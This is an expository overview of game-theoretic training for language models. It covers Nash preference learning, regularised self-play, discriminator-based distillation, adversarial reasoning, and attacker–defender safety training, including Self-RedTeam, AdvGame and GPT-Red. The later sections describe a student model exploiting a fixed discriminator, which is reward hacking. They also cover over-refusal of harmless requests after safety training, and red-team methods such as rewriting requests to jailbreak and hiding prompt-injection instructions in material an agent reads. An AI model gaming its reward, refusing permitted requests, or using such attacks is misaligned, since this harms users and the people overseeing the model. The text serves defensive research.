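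Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, do without the score. They train a model to predict $P(a\succ b)$, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers $a$ to $b$. Two language models, or policies, then compete to give the preferred answer:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\pi'}\ P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

Subtracting 1/2 from $P$ makes this a symmetric zero-sum game of the kind used for self-play.

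Their example has three answers and three groups of people. The first group prefers B to A, the second prefers A to C, the third prefers C to B, and each group is indifferent between the other pairs. If the groups are equally large, B beats A, A beats C and C beats B, each with probability 2/3. Scores would have to satisfy $r(B)>r(A)>r(C)>r(B)$, which is impossible. The same majorities can arise even if everyone's preferences are consistent, for example if one group ranks the answers B, A, C, another A, C, B and the third C, B, A.

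If the original three groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the answers fare as follows:

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Equilibrium probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 35% | 67.5% | 51.25% | 35% |
| B | 65% | – | 32.5% | 48.75% | 35% |
| C | 32.5% | 67.5% | – | 50% | 30% |

A reward model trained on equal numbers of comparisons for each pair gives A the highest score. Maximising that score always produces A, although B beats A in 65% of comparisons. If the first group grew to slightly more than a third of the population, maximising the score would always produce B, while the equilibrium would barely change. The scores also depend on which comparisons the developers collect, since data containing only A and B would favour B. Munos and colleagues argue that the near-even mixture better reflects the diversity of preferences,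 though it still gives each person an answer at random.

### How regularisation stops the cycle

Plain self-play does not find this mixture. A model that learns the best response to its latest copy moves from A to B, then to C and back to A. With very small steps, it circles the mixture instead. The usual remedy is to penalise each policy for moving away from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* gives the first player's payoff in this 2024 paper as

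$$P(\pi\succ\pi')-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the penalty adds the curvature the cyclic game lacks, making the payoff strictly concave in one policy and strictly convex in the other, so the game has a single equilibrium. Suppose the three groups are equally large, the reference model uses each answer equally often, and self-play adjusts the log-probabilities continuously. Near the equal mixture, the eigenvalues of the policy's motion are about $-\tau\pm0.096i$. Without the penalty ($\tau=0$), the policy circles the equal mixture. At $\tau=0.01$, each full circle brings it about 48% closer.

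The penalty also shifts the equilibrium. If the reference model chooses A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, then with $\tau=0.1$ the equilibrium is about 63% A, 30% B and 7% C. An opponent that always answered B would beat this mixture 59% of the time.

Munos and colleagues train the policy against a mixture of itself and the initial model. They prove that if the policy is a table of probabilities, the last iterate converges to the regularised equilibrium, so they don't need to store old policies. Another of their methods approximates fictitious play by using a running average of past parameters as the opponent.

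Optimistic updates can remove the bias. Chen, Zhou and Du (2025) prove in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that the last iterate of an optimistic method converges linearly to the original equilibrium after an initial phase. The theorem requires an equilibrium that gives every answer a positive probability. The three-answer game has one, but a real prompt also has nonsensical answers that lose to every sensible one, so no equilibrium would give them any probability. Lazarsfeld and colleagues' 2026 theorem for harmonic games covers the same kind of two-player game and has the same limitation.

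Both theorems concern the probabilities of listed answers, so they don't establish what happens to a network's weights. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the theory of learning from newly collected preferences as still limited. It adds that a model has to find opponents that expose the parts of the game it has learned poorly.

### Distillation against a discriminator

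Distillation trains a small student model to imitate a larger teacher. Companies often sell access to a teacher's answers but not to its probabilities, so the student has only text to learn from. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, turn this into a GAN-style game between the student $G$ and a discriminator $D$:

$$\max_G\ \min_D\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma\big(D(a_{\text{teacher}})-D(a_{\text{student}})\big)\big].$$

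An image GAN passes gradients from the discriminator through the pixels to the generator. Gradients can't pass through text in this way because it consists of discrete tokens, so the student instead uses reinforcement learning with $D(a_{\text{student}})$ as its reward. The student maximises this raw score, which means the training game is not zero-sum even though the written objective is. This change keeps the training signal strong when the discriminator easily rejects the student's answers, as the non-saturating loss does in image GANs.

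A student with 14 billion parameters, with GPT-5-Chat as its teacher, scored 52.1 on a set of chat prompts, where 50 means parity with reference answers written by GPT-4o. The teacher scored 51.7, and a student trained only to imitate the teacher's answers scored 50.6. For each run, Ye and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the highest score among those whose answers were of acceptable length, which may inflate the scores of all the trained models.

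When the discriminator was fixed, the student learned within about 300 steps to exploit it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. Training stayed stable for thousands of steps when the discriminator kept learning, but the two networks still had to be well matched at the start. Without prior training for the discriminator, a student with seven billion parameters scored 49.0, compared with 49.2 for imitation alone and 50.8 for the full method.

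A discriminator trained against only the latest student can forget earlier failures. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, September 2026) replaced half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from earlier steps. The student still trained only on its own new answers. Across two students and three judges, the change raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points over the original method. In one run, the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance once instead of six times.

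The best score for an answer is $\log(\tau/q)$ plus a constant, where $\tau$ is now the teacher's probability of giving it and $q$ is its probability among the student answers shown to the discriminator. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, the teacher uses two kinds of answer 80% and 20% of the time, and the current student uses them 20% and 80% of the time, so the scores of the two kinds differ by 2.77. Mixing in older answers that were split evenly reduces the gap to 2.01. The reward then reacts less to one version of the student, which is both a benefit and a cost.

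But even if the student matched the teacher exactly, the older answers would still make the scores unequal and push the student past its target. The memory covers only about 16 steps, which should keep this error small. The original method also looks less impressive in the same experiments, where its average advantage over plain imitation ranged from 0.1 to 2.4 points, depending on the student and the judge.

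### A discriminator for reasoning

A discriminator can also judge the steps of an argument. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, train a model that solves mathematics problems alongside a discriminator that reads the solution in slices of around 320 tokens. The discriminator gives each slice a yes or no for soundness. The two rewards are

$$R_{\text{reasoner}}=R_{\text{answer}}+R_{\text{slices}},\qquad R_{\text{disc}}=R_{\text{GAN}}+\tfrac12R_{\text{align}}.$$

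The reasoner earns a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, plus the fraction of its slices that the discriminator approves. The discriminator's objective has two terms. The first is the original GAN objective, with slices of reference solutions as the real data. The second rewards verdicts that match the correctness of the final answer. Both players gain when the discriminator approves slices of a correct solution, so the game is not zero-sum.

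On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, a reasoner with seven billion parameters improved as follows:

| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 54.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 56.3% |
| With a fixed discriminator | 58.6% |
| With a discriminator trained on $R_{\text{GAN}}$ alone | 60.2% |
| With a discriminator trained on both rewards | 61.3% |

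Training the discriminator added 2.7 points, or less than one problem, though these figures are averages over 30 runs. On AIME25 the gain was 2.3 points. The full method took 19 hours, compared with 16 for reinforcement learning on final answers alone.

Language models' output often collapses in variety when they train by reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues found no such collapse, as the average uncertainty of the model's word choices barely changed. In a separate test, they trained the discriminator to recognise the reasoning style of Google's Gemini. Human experts could tell the reasoner's work from Gemini's 82.3% of the time before training and 55.9% after, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

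### Attackers and defenders

In safety training, an attacker rewrites requests to make a defender misbehave, and the defender learns to resist while remaining useful. This resembles the adversarial training of image classifiers, except that the attacker is a model that keeps what it learns.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. As the attacker, it rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and as the defender, it answers the rewritten version. A separate classifier judges the exchange. The defender earns rewards for giving harmless answers, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and the attacker receives the opposite reward. Including harmless requests prevents the defender from winning by refusing everything.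 The full game is not exactly zero-sum because it also includes rewards for using the correct format and keeping the original intent.

A theorem about the zero-sum game at the core of the training shows that, at equilibrium, the defender gives a safe answer to every prompt. The defender can always earn a reward of zero with a simple refusal, so its equilibrium reward is at least zero. No prompt from the attacker can push the reward below that equilibrium value, and the theorem counts any answer with a non-negative reward as safe. But training may not reach an equilibrium, and even there the answers are safe only according to the judge's ratings.

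Self-play helped on most tests. With a model of 14 billion parameters, attacks from the WildJailbreak collection succeeded 74.2% of the time before training, 50.5% after training against fixed attacks and 37.2% after self-play. On another collection, DAN, self-play gave no advantage: attacks succeeded 10.6% of the time after self-play and 10.4% after training against fixed attacks. A stronger attack that adapts over several turns of conversation still succeeded 66% of the time. Both methods also included training on ordinary answers to preserve the model's conversational ability.

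Training the attacker against a fixed opponent caused it to collapse onto a single tactic, which it used in 86.3% of its attacks. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to both the shared model and the zero-sum reward. They argue that a model that can write attacks is itself unsafe, and that an attacker rewarded for any poor answer can win by making the defender produce gibberish. Their method, AdvGame, uses separate models. The attacker wins if the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, so it has to disguise one kind of request as the other. A judge compares pairs of answers, and the training examples come from copies of both models whose weights are slowly moving averages of the originals' weights.

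For a defender with seven billion parameters, removing one part at a time gave these attack success rates:

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker not trained to succeed | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores answers one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaging of weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Training the attacker helped, but averaging the weights mattered more. Paulus and colleagues suggest that without averaging, the models overfit to each other's latest changes.

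The comparison with Self-RedTeam, whose rates were 16.8%, 41.1% and 36.3%, does not show whether the game should be zero-sum. A version of AdvGame that kept separate models and its own reward rules, but used a reinforcement learning method closer to Self-RedTeam's, had rates of 14.9%, 22.3% and 31.7%. Much of the remaining gain therefore came from the pairwise judge, the averaging and the training objective. Training for safety also reduced usefulness. A second defender, based on Llama, complied with 69.9% of harmless requests worded to look suspicious, down from 98.8% before training.

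OpenAI has used the approach at a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker whose training took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. The attacker specialises in prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. It is rewarded for achieving its goal, and the defender is rewarded for resisting the attack and completing its original task. These rewards are usually not exact opposites, so the game is generally not zero-sum.

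In smaller controlled runs, the attacker's success rate repeatedly dipped as the defender learned to block a strategy, then recovered when the attacker found another. Later attackers were better than earlier ones against almost every saved version of the defender. The defender's robustness on separate tests also rose fairly steadily and ended higher than after training against fixed attackers. Both results suggest that skill accumulated, as it does in a transitive game, even though the dips and recoveries look like cycling.

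Keeping the attacks varied was harder. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues found that using several defenders with different strengths encouraged the attacker to look for each one's weaknesses. When they trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In scenarios kept out of training, GPT-Red succeeded against the new model in fewer than 4% of attempts.
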